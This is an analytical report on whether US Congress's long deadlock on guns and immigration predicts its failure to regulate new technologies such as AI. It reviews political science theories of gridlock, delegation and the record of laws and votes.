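# Does Gridlock on Familiar Political Issues Predict Failure to Regulate New Technology?

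## The argument and what would count as a test of it

Gridlock is the failure of a legislature to change policy on an issue that is on its agenda. In the United States, the usual examples are guns and immigration, which the two main parties have fought over for decades. Many commentators predict from that record that a Congress unable to settle old disputes, whose facts everyone roughly understands, will not manage to write rules for a new technology that few of its members understand. They mostly make this prediction about artificial intelligence (AI), but the reasoning would be just as strong or weak for gene editing or cryptocurrency.

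Published versions of the forecast often start from Congress's record on technology, which is closer to AI than guns are. Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy*, a news article of June 2026, opens with "Congress has a long history of failing to regulate technology" and says AI is heading the same way. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*, an account of a September 2023 hearing, says that no federal law meant to regulate the tech sector had passed since the Microsoft antitrust case of the late 1990s. That overstates the case, since the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 set rules for commercial e-mail, but senators at the hearing conceded the general point. *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes the record as a sequence: Washington notices a problem, hearings lead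 nowhere, Europe legislates, and finally California does.

Others start from party conflict. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and media, opposed a plan for a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI rules. In *Congress Risks Failing the Next Generation on AI*, the group says it distrusts Congress to regulate AI alone because "partisan gridlock" has derailed even basic updates to online privacy and safety law.

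### A strong form and a weak form

The strong form of the inference is deductive. It holds that failure at a simple task proves incapacity for a complex one, just as a person who cannot lift 20 kilograms cannot lift 50. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came close to this form in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), an essay about governments generally. His easy task was a ban on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. The Covid pandemic had just killed millions of people, public money paid for much of the research, and by his account only a handful of researchers wanted it. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the case that it is dangerous is more abstract. Soares argued that if the world could not coordinate on the pathogens, it would not coordinate on AI, and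 by October 2022 campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing" on the pathogens.

The weak form of the argument says only that gridlock on familiar issues makes failure on a new one more likely. One reply in defense of Soares falls back on this position, arguing that Covid does not prove that governments get everything wrong, but that it was the closest trial anyone was likely to get and people should lower their hopes accordingly. Rep. Gerry Connolly reasoned similarly at a House hearing described in Just Security's *House Meeting on White House AI Overreach Highlights Congressional Inaction*. He doubted that bills on the government's own use of AI would pass soon, given the pace of Congress.

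A single law on a hard technical subject refutes the strong form of the argument. The weak form is consistent with any number of such laws, so its defenders need to say how much gridlock changes the odds of regulation.

Some politicians take the same record as a reason to act. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Sen. Richard Blumenthal said in May 2023, before calling action on AI an obligation, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*. Truthdig's *Media Refuses to Hold Lawmakers Accountable on AI Regulation* (2023) argues that a forecast of failure can also give lawmakers an excuse not to act. Either way, the past record affects what legislators do next, and a simple extrapolation leaves that out.

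### How a bill becomes law in the United States

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. Both must pass the same text of a bill. Each Congress lasts two years. A bill that has not passed by the end dies, and a member must introduce it again for the next Congress to consider it.

A new bill goes first to a committee, and most bills get no further. The committee's chair decides whether to take up a bill, so one person can stop a measure that most members support. In 2022 a House committee approved a broad data privacy bill with overwhelming bipartisan support. Sen. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, then blocked it almost single-handedly by declining to take it up, according to Politico's *‘It’s got everyone’s attention'*. Technology poses an added difficulty because no single committee is responsible for it.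 Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023) counts at least ten hearings on AI, spread over eight committees or subcommittees, in the four months to early July 2023.

The House passes bills by simple majority. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, a step called cloture, and since one party rarely holds 60 seats, most laws need votes from both parties. The president can then sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Bill Clinton's veto of Republican spending cuts in 1995 led to a 21-day government shutdown, which Brennan Center staff cite along with a later 43-day shutdown as evidence of how gridlocked the system can get.

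A must-pass bill is one that Congress can hardly let fail, such as the annual defense or spending bill, and members attach other measures to it to get them past the obstacles above. *Tech* (2026), a news analysis on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, called continued gridlock "hardly a risky bet" but named the defense bill as the most likely vehicle for an AI deal late in the year. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, can split a party. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), House Republican leaders favor broad limits on state AI rules, while Republicans who care about states' rights join many Democrats in opposing those limits.

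### What the inference takes for granted

Inferring failure on AI from gridlock on guns assumes that issues can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, with guns low and AI high, but gun bills and AI bills are hard in different ways. Complexity is how much specialist knowledge people need to write and judge a rule on an issue. Salience is how much attention the issue gets from the public and the press. Partisan salience is the degree to which people know the issue as a fight between the parties, and an issue can be salient without it. Gun policy has low complexity and very high partisan salience, while a rule on radio interference has high complexity and very low partisan salience. A legislature that fails on one will not necessarily fail on the other.

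Soares posted his essay on the forum LessWrong as So8res, and the best objections there concern this assumption. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even if the first is objectively harder, and put the remaining hope for sane AI policy at perhaps 10%. Another commenter argued that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states wanted the weapons far more. A third recalled Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, with chemical weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning as examples. This measures difficulty by demand instead of complexity. AI does not look easy by that measure, since many people want it and it earns a great deal of money.

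The inference also assumes that the same causes block both kinds of bill. Some causes, such as cloture and the short calendar, affect all bills, but others differ. Members have settled but opposing views on guns, whereas they often do not know what to think about new technology. Sen. Dick Durbin said that the committees responsible for AI were "hardly up to the challenge" in their own knowledge (Straight Arrow News, *Senate chairman says Congress ‘hardly up to the challenge’ of regulating AI*). Samuel Hammond, an economist at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that he hears from congressional staff whose only instruction is that their boss wants to do something on AI. The article traces part of the gap to the closing of the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports for Congress over 23 years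 and cost $22 million a year when Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s. Money and staff can fix this kind of knowledge gap, but they would not help resolve the dispute over guns.

The causes can converge, however. Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements on AI in *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* (2026). She classified nearly 70% of the Republicans as generally positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as generally critical, although members recalled real cooperation only three years before. Mathur admits the sorting was subjective, and a dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group after their offices objected. Voters in both parties mostly oppose data centers near their homes, so an issue can be salient without becoming a party fight. If a technical issue does become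 a party fight, the same obstacles that block a gun bill will block a bill on that issue, and gridlock on familiar issues becomes a better predictor of failure to regulate it.

Finally, the argument assumes that familiar issues are a fair sample of what a legislature can do, but the sample is almost certainly biased. An issue stays familiar because nobody has settled it, and the disputes that Congress does settle drop out of the news. A person who lists the issues that come to mind will find gridlock nearly everywhere, whatever the true rate. A commenter on So8res's essay raised the same worry, that many sensible things large governments have done are not prominent enough to come to mind.

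### What counts as success

Regulatory success here means an enacted, binding statute that constrains the technology. This deliberately narrow definition excludes the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which shows that Congress can pass a very large technology law but mainly funds chip factories and research. It also excludes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1990s provision that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post, because that law is binding but removes a constraint. A federal law that only preempted state AI rules would be excluded for the same reason.

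The Radio Act of 1927 qualifies as a test. Radio was new and technical, and Congress delegated the detailed rules to a new commission, which it told to ensure that broadcasts served the public interest. Adam Scott Wandt, a professor of public policy, cites the act in The Washington Times (2024) as a warning, because the mandate grew into a rule on balanced coverage that in his view chilled speech for decades. He may be right, but the act still counts against the claim that lack of expertise prevents legislation, because Congress was able to pass it, whether or not it turned out well.

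Agency rules, executive orders and state laws count separately, as substitutes for an act of Congress, though they can matter more than one. Lawfare's *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies* criticizes looking only at Congress, since agencies, investors and scientists also restrain technologies. By mid-2026, state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer. Yet a president can revoke an executive order, and a state law applies only in that state unless companies choose to follow it everywhere.

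If no new law passes, the status quo stays in force, and for a new technology that often means no specific rule. A test also needs a deadline after which the lack of a law counts as failure. Sen. Chuck Schumer's plan for the CHIPS and Science Act was a vague announcement in 2019 and became law three years later in very different form, so a test that scored it in 2020 would have recorded gridlock. According to one reply to Soares, campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant reform.

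### Why a constant cannot predict

If Congress stalls on guns in every session, it stalls both in sessions that pass a technology bill and in sessions that don't, so the stall doesn't help predict whether a bill will pass. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the technology bill fails, divided by its probability if the bill passes. Multiplying the prior odds of failure by this ratio gives the updated odds. Here both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

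In an invented set of 20 Congresses, a technology bill fails 15 times and passes 5 times. Without any information about gun legislation, the chance of failure is 75%. The table gives three possible histories of gun legislation over the same period.

| Invented history | Guns stall when the technology bill fails | Guns stall when it passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the technology bill fails, given a stall on guns |
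|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns always stall | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 75% |
| Stalls vary together with technology | 12 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 2 | 86% |
| Stalls vary independently | 12 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 75% |

In the middle row the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.4, so a stall on guns raises the odds that the technology bill fails from 3:1 to 6:1. Movement on guns is also evidence, since the technology bill fails in only three of the six of those Congresses that have it. The last row shows that variation alone is not enough, because the two outcomes also have to vary together.

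A defender of the inference can reasonably reply that it concerns what kind of legislature Congress is, not which session will pass a bill, and that a long record of stalling is evidence of that. The comparison is then between two hypotheses, a Congress able to regulate technology and one unable to. Suppose the two are equally likely at the start and the unable Congress would always stall on guns. If the able Congress would also stall on guns nine times in ten, because the parties are so far apart, a stall is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely from the unable Congress, and the chance that Congress is unable rises from 50% to about 53%. A stall on a measure that few people oppose would be stronger evidence. If the able Congress would leave such a measure undone only four times in ten, and the unable one always would, the ratio is 2.5 and the chance rises from 50% to about 71%.

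On these numbers, failure on a technical measure with weak opponents is considerably stronger evidence that a government will fail to regulate new technology than failure on a bitter party dispute, which is very weak evidence. This favors Soares's choice of gain-of-function research over the usual choice of guns, although gain-of-function research is only one case, and the argument still treats the ability to regulate as a single trait.

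Testing the argument requires cases in which either gridlock or the regulation of technology varies. One test is whether technology bills advanced in periods when familiar issues did. Another is to compare technologies while gridlock stays constant. If Congress regulated one technology but not another while guns and immigration stayed deadlocked, gridlock on those issues cannot explain the difference. Legislatures abroad, which have different parties and rules, offer a further comparison.

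## Theories of why legislatures stall, and what they imply for technical issues

Whether a stall on guns has any bearing on a technology bill depends on what causes the stall. Political scientists have several explanations of gridlock, and these lead to different forecasts for new, technical issues. If the parties stall because each gains from the fight, for example, a bill on an obscure technology may still pass.

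### Pivotal politics and the gridlock interval

Keith Krehbiel gives the most exact explanation in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). In his account, the vote that decides a bill is usually the one that ends a filibuster (prolonged debate that keeps the Senate from voting) or overrides a veto, rather than the one that completes a simple majority. Krehbiel argues that divided government, which commentators often blame for gridlock, makes little difference, since gridlock is also common when one party holds both the White House and Congress.

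Magazinnik (2020), in slides for the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describes lawmaking as a sequence of moves. First, the legislator in the middle, with as many colleagues to the left as to the right, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The senator whose vote completes the 60 needed for cloture then decides whether the bill goes forward. If it does, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

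Suppose the 100 senators are evenly spaced on a line from 1 on the left to 100 on the right, and each prefers the policy closer to their own position. The president is at 20. For brevity, this example omits the House, which also matters. A bill that moves policy left needs 60 votes, which its sponsors gather starting from the left, so they need senator 60. The president vetoes a bill that moves policy right, so its sponsors need 67 votes to override. They gather those starting from the right, so they need senator 34.

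If the current policy is at 50, senator 60 refuses every move to the left and senator 34 refuses every move to the right, so nothing passes. The same holds for any policy from 34 to 60, a range that Krehbiel's followers call the gridlock interval. A policy at 58 stays there even though a majority of senators want to move it left.

A policy at 80 can move to about 50, the position the senators in the middle prefer, because senator 60 stands 20 places from 80 and accepts anything closer, down to 40. A policy at 65 can move only as far as 55, because senator 60 stands just five places from it and refuses anything further left.

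| Current policy | Senator whose vote decides | New policy | Votes for the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 | about 50 | about 70, over a veto |
| 30 | 34 | 38 | 67, over a veto |
| 50 | 34 and 60 both refuse | 50 | no bill passes |
| 65 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| 80 | 60 | about 50 | about 65 |

The last column accounts for two patterns Krehbiel set out to explain. When Congress passes a major law, it usually does so with many more votes than a majority requires, and the votes usually come from both parties.

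Elections shift the interval. With a president at 80 instead of 20, the president may veto moves to the left, and the interval runs from 41 to 67. A policy at 37 can now change, while a policy at 63 no longer can. Magazinnik uses family leave as the textbook case of gridlock. The existing policy lay between the middle of Congress and the senators whose votes an override needed, and the president stood to the right of both. George H. W. Bush vetoed family-leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and Bill Clinton signed one within weeks of taking office in 1993.

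So a wide gap between the parties does not by itself mean deadlock. Gordon and Landa (2018) argue more generally that the distance between the parties' favored policies is not enough to measure potential conflict, because conflict also depends on where the status quo and the proposed alternatives lie.

### Why famous deadlocks are a selected sample

Suppose the current policies on 100 issues each sit at a different point from 1 to 100. With the president at 20, the Senate can change 73 of these policies but not the 27 that lie from 34 to 60. Once it has changed the 73, all 100 lie in that range, so the next Congress, with the same members and president, can pass nothing. An observer who saw only the second Congress would conclude that Congress fails on every issue, although it had just changed policy on 73 of them.

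The 27 policies that never moved are the most likely to become famous. A policy near the middle displeases people at both ends of the line, so activists on each side keep campaigning and neither side can win. Decades of deadlock on guns or immigration are good evidence that the current policy lies inside the interval, but weak evidence of what Congress would do with a policy outside it.

Woon and Cook (2015), in *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies*, found the same oversight in earlier statistical tests of Krehbiel's theory. Those tests assumed that current policies stay spread evenly along the line, as if past Congresses had never moved any of them, but the theory implies that lawmaking gradually moves policies from outside the interval into it.

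A new technology starts with no specific rule, a policy that no Congress chose. That policy is a position on the line, and it may lie far outside the interval. If the line runs from strict rules on the left to none on the right, and only ten or so senators want none, the policy starts near 90 and the Senate can move it to the middle. But the policy could also lie inside the interval. If 41 senators prefer no rule to any rule that the other 59 would vote for, no bill passes and the new issue stalls like the old ones. The theory doesn't determine which case applies to a given technology.

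Having "no specific rule" may often be less extreme than it sounds. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the general law of fraud, contract and injury already governs new technologies, much as it governed old ones. Dickinson wants to persuade lawmakers to hold back. But if the description is right, the real status quo is closer to the middle than 90 is, and deadlock is more likely than the absence of a statute would suggest.

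Events also affect policy on a new technology. An accident can change what senators want, and a state law or court ruling can change what the status quo permits. Woon and Cook include such random shocks in their model because, without them, a stable Congress would soon run out of policies it could change. Senators' views on an old dispute have usually had decades to harden, so a single event changes them less.

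Fast change can work against a bill as well. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) summarizes a model by Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Antoine Loeper of the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, in which a policy enacted today becomes the status quo for later votes. In the line of 100, senator 60 decides whether a strict rule passes, but senator 34 decides whether the Senate can later loosen it. Senator 60 may favor a rule this year and still vote against it, for fear of being unable to get rid of it if the technology turns out to be harmless. This fear should be strongest when the facts are least certain, as they are with most new technology. An expiry date would remove much of the fear, because the rule would lapse unless Congress renewed it.

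The evidence for pivotal politics is mixed. The theory mainly predicts that Congress passes fewer laws when the gridlock interval is wider, but for years researchers found little support for this. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the Ideological Content of Landmark Laws*, suspected that earlier researchers had counted the wrong laws, since the theory concerns only disputes between left and right. They split a standard list of landmark laws into ideological and nonideological ones. When the interval was wider, Congress passed fewer ideological laws, as Krehbiel predicted, but more nonideological ones.

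If that second result holds, the usual inference from gridlock to inaction is backwards for technical issues that don't divide left from right. The Congresses with the most room for deadlock on ideological matters passed more laws on other matters. But the list starts in 1946, so there are only a few dozen Congresses to compare, and the result depends on how one classifies the laws.

### Parties that gain from a fight

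Krehbiel's model includes individual legislators with fixed views but no parties. Political scientist Frances Lee argues in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that Democratic and Republican senators routinely fight over matters on which liberals and conservatives broadly agree, because the two parties compete for power. Each party gains when the other looks incompetent or corrupt, whatever the subject of the bill.

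Lee thinks close elections make this worse. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, she explains that a minority party that expects to win back Congress soon has little reason to compromise now. For decades before 1980, the Democrats' majority looked permanent, so Republicans who wanted influence bargained with committee chairs and got some of their preferences into bills. Lee warns against nostalgia for that period, when much of the fighting took place inside the Democratic Party.

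Presidents add to the conflict. In an earlier article, *Dividers, not uniters* (2008), Lee examined Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda, even after controlling for the content of the issue. Members of the president's party share the credit for the president's successes, which may hurt their opponents. A president who champions a technical cause may therefore reduce the other party's support for it.

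Party conflict does not always stop a bill. Roll Call's *Ideology Isn't Source of All Partisanship* (2013) describes a bill to authorize 23 water projects at a cost of $3.1 billion. The parties split almost perfectly over the terms of debate, and then the House passed the bill by 417 to 3. In the 2011–2012 Congress, votes on terms of debate made up 17% of the votes that set one party against the other. Counting party-line votes will therefore overstate gridlock.

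Lee's theory implies that technical issues have no special protection from partisan conflict, because if parties fight over subjects that have no left or right side, they can fight over anything, including chip design. A technical bill is safe only while so few voters notice it that neither party can gain by blocking it. On this account, gridlock depends on partisan salience rather than complexity, which fits the popular idea of a "Secret Congress" that legislates well when the public isn't paying attention.

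Statistical work partly supports the connection. *Parties, Pivots, and Policy* (Richman 2011) estimates where current policies lie and finds that parties and pivotal voters together produce gridlock. Woon and Cook conclude that parties use their control of the agenda only on highly salient legislation. Their *Supporting Information* (2015) compares models for the Congresses from 1947 to 2000, using lists of issues at several levels of salience. The model without parties generally fit about as well as any rival or better on the broad lists that include lesser issues, but a model in which the majority party decides what the chamber may vote on fit best on the list of only the most salient issues.

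How partisan an issue is can also change. Jochim (2012), in *The Making of Partisan Issues*, followed 18 issues in Congress from 1975 to 2004 and found that partisanship varied both between issues and within the same issue over time. Complexity does not permanently protect an issue from partisanship. *Structure of Policy Conflict* (2006), a conference paper, traces how people in politics turn a complex, many-sided issue into a highly partisan one. Once this process starts, voters who take their opinions from party leaders speed it up.

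### Scarce attention

Low salience can also keep policy from changing, which Lee's theory leaves out. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), start from the fact that a legislature can attend to only a few problems at a time. Small groups of specialists in committees, agencies and industry handle most policy and change it slightly or not at all. Occasionally a crisis or a new way of describing the problem draws in the wider legislature, and policy changes a great deal in a short time.

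The attention theory therefore predicts long inaction on a new technology followed by one large law. A Cato Institute review of Baumgartner's later book on lobbying reports the same pattern of pervasive stasis with occasional large changes. According to the review, the book attributes most of the stasis to complexity and limited knowledge and seldom blames special interests. This suggests that legislatures will take longer to act on a technical issue than on a simple one.

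Limited time can cause long delays in the example of the line of 100 senators. The Senate has a coalition willing and able to change each of 73 of the 100 policies. If it has time for ten in each two-year Congress, it needs eight Congresses, or 16 years, to change them all. Some issues will wait more than a decade even if no one is determined to block them. This is not gridlock as defined here, because those issues have not reached the agenda, but the technology still goes without a statute.

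Unlike pivotal politics, limited attention also explains how gridlock on familiar issues could hold up technology regulation. Guns and immigration take up hearings, floor time and press coverage, so a long fight over them can crowd out a technology bill that nobody opposes. One way to avoid this is to attach the technology bill to a must-pass bill, which already has a place on the calendar.

Once legislators take up a bill, it is more likely to survive if its subject isn't a prominent partisan issue. But they are less likely to take up a subject that gets little attention. A technology bill probably has the best chance when its subject worries voters in both parties at about the same time.

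### Who wins when few people watch

Passing a law with little public attention may also affect what it contains. The political scientist William Gormley proposed in 1986 that the politics of regulation varies with an issue's salience and complexity, and he named four common patterns.

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Hearing room politics | Operating room politics |
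| **Low salience** | Street-level politics | Board room politics |

Gun control is an example of "hearing room" politics, in which politicians and citizen groups argue in public about an issue everyone feels able to judge. In "operating room" politics, such as disputes over the safety of a new drug, the public cares just as much but depends on experts. "Street-level" politics leaves decisions to the inspectors who apply the rules. Radio interference is an example of "board room" politics, in which agency staff and companies settle a technical question that the public ignores. Most new technologies start in the board room, and some move to the operating room after an accident or a scare.

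Companies have the advantage in board room politics. Gormley (1983), in *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation*, had earlier compared citizen groups with "proxy advocates", officials such as an attorney general who speak for consumers in regulatory proceedings. He hypothesized that citizen groups would be effective on issues of low technical complexity. This implies that on complex issues the public needs a paid advocate with a technical staff.

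James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classified rules by who pays and who benefits. When a few firms gain and everyone else pays a little, the firms lobby and meet little resistance, which Wilson called client politics. When a few firms pay and each member of the public gains a little, the firms have a strong reason to fight the rule, while citizens have little reason to defend it. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics because such a law needs a campaigner who can rouse the public, usually with the help of a scandal. The usual example is Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, which led to federal safety standards in 1966.

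A safety rule for a new technology usually falls under entrepreneurial politics, because its benefits are spread thinly across the public while its costs fall on a few developers. Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist (2006), in *Contemporary Regulatory Policy*, observe that regulated companies bitterly opposed the safety and environmental rules that spread after the late 1960s because those rules imposed large costs on them. Wilson's theory therefore implies that a strict law needs public attention, but Lee's implies that attention invites a party fight. If both are right, the conditions for a strict law exist only while the public is aroused and the parties have not yet divided, which may not last long.

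Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) examined rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers tended to get their way while the subject stayed obscure, because they knew it well and politicians had no reason to learn it. Their advantage shrank when voters began to care. By this reasoning, a technology law that passes easily and quietly may be one that the industry wanted or at least could accept.

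An industry can want regulation. Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist summarize the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that companies seek rules that keep competitors out. Dickinson expects the same in technology, where the largest firms are likely to shape the rules intended to constrain them. Laws that get little public attention can also remove constraints. In December 2000 Congress passed a year-end spending bill that included an act exempting most privately negotiated derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, from federal oversight. The subject was highly complex, and few voters had heard of it. The act would count as a failure under this report's definition of regulatory success.

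*Frankenstein's bills* (Kellogg 2026), an Oxford master's thesis, tested the idea on laws from France, the United States and the European Union. It measures how far the text of each section departs from the law's title and how long the section is relative to the rest. As quiet politics predicts, higher spending by lobbyists was associated with more off-topic provisions, but not on highly salient issues. However, the measure cannot distinguish favors to lobbyists from other off-topic provisions, such as a strict technology rule attached to the defense bill.

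Quiet politics works only while nobody draws attention to it, as Kellogg's own example of a quiet provision illustrates. Backers of a ban on state regulation of AI put it into the large 2025 budget bill, but opponents drew attention to it and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### Writing rules for what members do not understand

Most of these theories assume that members know which policy they want. The popular argument is that they don't, and that Congress lacks the knowledge to write the rules at all. The usual answer is delegation, in which Congress sets a goal in the statute and leaves the detailed rules to an agency with specialists, as it did for radio in 1927.

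Delegation also makes agreement easier, because members who cannot agree on a limit can agree on who should set it. *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025), from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which wants narrower delegation, argues that members who leave the whole solution to an agency can still claim credit for it, at less political risk. Either way, Congress can act without mastering the detail.

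In *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, Lavertu (2013) studied statutes from 1947 to 1992 and measured public attention with Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Congress gave agencies less discretion on the issues that the public ranked highest over the long run. This long-run attention predicted delegation much better than divided government did, but attention at the time of enactment predicted little or nothing.

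While a technology gets little public attention, Congress can leave the hard questions to an agency. Once it has been prominent for years, members want to settle more of the details themselves, which they are least equipped to do. On this evidence, complexity does the most harm when an issue also stays prominent for a long time.

Congress has had less expertise of its own since the Office of Technology Assessment closed in 1995. Lee adds that members and committees now hire many more communications specialists, often people without much policy knowledge, because the parties are always campaigning. But Congress has regulated technology without the office, passing the Radio Act in 1927, before the office opened in 1972, and the CAN-SPAM Act on commercial e-mail in 2003. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, also set up a science and technology team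 in 2019 that does some of the same work. The loss of expertise probably made bills slower and worse, but it cannot explain why Congress regulates one technology and ignores another in the same years.

The courts pose a newer difficulty. For 40 years judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the Court's "major questions doctrine", an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Before *Loper Bright*, Spence (2022) argued in *Naïve Administrative Law* that this trend comes at a bad time, because complex problems such as climate change need careful deliberation combined with expertise, which Congress is ill-suited to provide "in the best of times".

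After these rulings, Congress can still give an agency discretion, as the Court accepted in *Loper Bright*, and can still direct an agency in plain words to set a limit. Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* describes a version of the major questions doctrine, associated with Justice Amy Coney Barrett, that rests on the claim that Congress does not hide large grants of power in vague language. A stricter limit on delegation itself remains possible, and Pacific Legal Foundation points to a dissent by Justice Neil Gorsuch in *Gundy v. United States* (2019) that would revive it. The Court declined to do so in June 2025, when it upheld a broad delegation to the Federal Communications Commission over telephone and internet subsidies.

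Congress can also write detailed laws. Farhang (2021) examined the content of statutes and found that in the era of polarization, Congress enacted a growing volume of significant regulatory policy, in fewer and larger laws, and increasingly chose designs that limit agencies and presidents. Members who distrust the other party's president have a reason to write detailed requirements into law.

The rulings may even increase the demand for new statutes. An agency could once stretch an old law to cover a new technology, but now it risks losing in court if it tries. On the line of 100 senators, the agency's rule had held policy near the middle, and striking it down sends policy back toward 90, where the Senate can pass a law to change it. This would happen only if enough senators dislike having no rule, so the effect will differ from one technology to another.

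The broadest claim is that law always lags technology. In The Washington Times, Adam Scott Wandt writes that information about AI changes weekly, too fast for nontechnical political groups to follow. He gives an example from the 1960s, when a California legislator proposed banning cars with internal-combustion engines. Members of Congress introduced similar bills, one of which would have phased the engines out within three years. Wandt argues that the ban would have been a mistake because gasoline cars later became much cleaner.

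The Clean Air Act of 1970 answers much of his point. It required cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade and let manufacturers decide how to make them. The deadlines slipped, but Congress did not need to know how a catalytic converter would work. A statute that sets the result and leaves the means open goes out of date more slowly than one that specifies a technology.

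Dickinson raises the better objection that agencies lag too. Rulemaking has become so slow and so open to lawsuits that agencies often avoid it and leave outdated rules in place, a problem lawyers call ossification. Delegation therefore reduces the lag less than its defenders hope, especially when rules are written for one version of a technology. Dickinson would rely on judges to apply general law case by case. This works tolerably for fraud or defamation, where victims can sue afterwards, but badly for harms that are widespread, hard to trace or too large for anyone to compensate.

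Even if law does lag every technology, the lag does not help much with prediction, because it cannot explain why Congress eventually regulated some technologies and not others. The same is true of a permanent stall on guns.

### What each theory predicts

The theories can all be partly right, since a bill has to get past every obstacle they describe. They differ most on how much a deadlock on guns or immigration helps predict whether a legislature will regulate a new technology.

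| Theory | What stops a bill | Forecast for a new technical issue | What deadlock on guns or immigration adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal politics | The current policy lies inside the gridlock interval | Passes if "no rule" lies outside the interval, stalls if inside | Almost nothing, because old disputes are the ones stuck inside |
| Fear of lock-in | Members doubt that they could later undo a rule | Stalls while the facts are uncertain, less so with an expiry date | Little |
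| Party competition | One party gains by denying the other a success | Passes while few voters notice, stalls once a party or president makes it a cause | Little at first, a great deal once the parties have taken sides |
| Scarce attention | Nobody takes the bill up | Long neglect, then a large law after a crisis | Something, because old disputes use up time |
| Wilson's costs and benefits | The firms that would pay are organized and the public is not | Strict law needs a campaigner and public anger | Little, since who pays matters more |
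| Quiet politics | Business knows the subject and politicians do not | Easy passage for laws that the industry accepts, which may be weak | Little |
| Lack of expertise | Members cannot judge the details | Passes if Congress delegates clearly, stalls if members insist on settling the details | Nothing, because the facts about guns are not what divides members |
| Law lags technology | Procedure is slower than invention | A late rule or none, for every technology | Nothing, because the lag applies to all of them |

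## What counts of laws and votes show

Congress's record of laws and votes is a partial check on the theories, which differ on which bills Congress can pass. Even a simple count depends on the unit. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) makes the Congress of 2023–2024 look like a historic failure. Axios' editors had to change "laws" to "bills" in the headline. But Craig Volden, a professor of public policy at the University of Virginia, judged the same Congress nearly as productive as the one before it. In UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*, he counts more than 200 bills that became law on their own and another 200 inside larger packages.

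*Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) finds that Congress passes fewer laws than it did in the mid-twentieth century but no fewer pages of law. The Congresses of 2019–2020 and 2021–2022 set records for volume. Members now put more into each law, so counting laws understates how much Congress does. Counting pages can make Congress look more active on a subject than it is, because a long spending law may contain no rule on that subject. Neither count includes issues on which Congress tried and failed to act.

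### Binder's gridlock score

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, devised the best-known measure that includes failures to legislate. David Mayhew of Yale had listed the important laws of each Congress and found that divided government produced about as many as unified government. Binder replied that the number of laws passed should be compared with the number of issues Congress faced. Twelve major laws would be a good record for a Congress that faced 15 major issues but a poor one for a Congress that faced 60.

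Binder's team built its agenda of policy issues by reading more than 15,000 unsigned *New York Times* editorials from 1947 to 1996, according to Loffredo and Yun (2025) in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*. The team then looked for bills on each issue and checked whether Congress had enacted any. An issue counted whether the newspaper favored action or opposed it, according to Brookings' *3 charts that capture the rise in congressional gridlock*. The gridlock score is the percentage of issues still unresolved when a Congress ends. Binder gives most weight to salient issues, those with at least four editorials in one Congress.

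Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, extended the series to 2012. According to Brookings' summary of the paper, gridlock had risen steadily over half a century and reached 75% of salient issues. Binder cautioned that a better assessment might have to wait a decade. Binder (2015) argued that Congress's capacity to solve problems had fallen to new lows even where it and the president had reached agreement. American University's lecture slides *Legislating in polarized times* (2018) extend the series to 2015–2016. Deals remain possible, according to the slides, when both parties think that refusing would hurt them too much.

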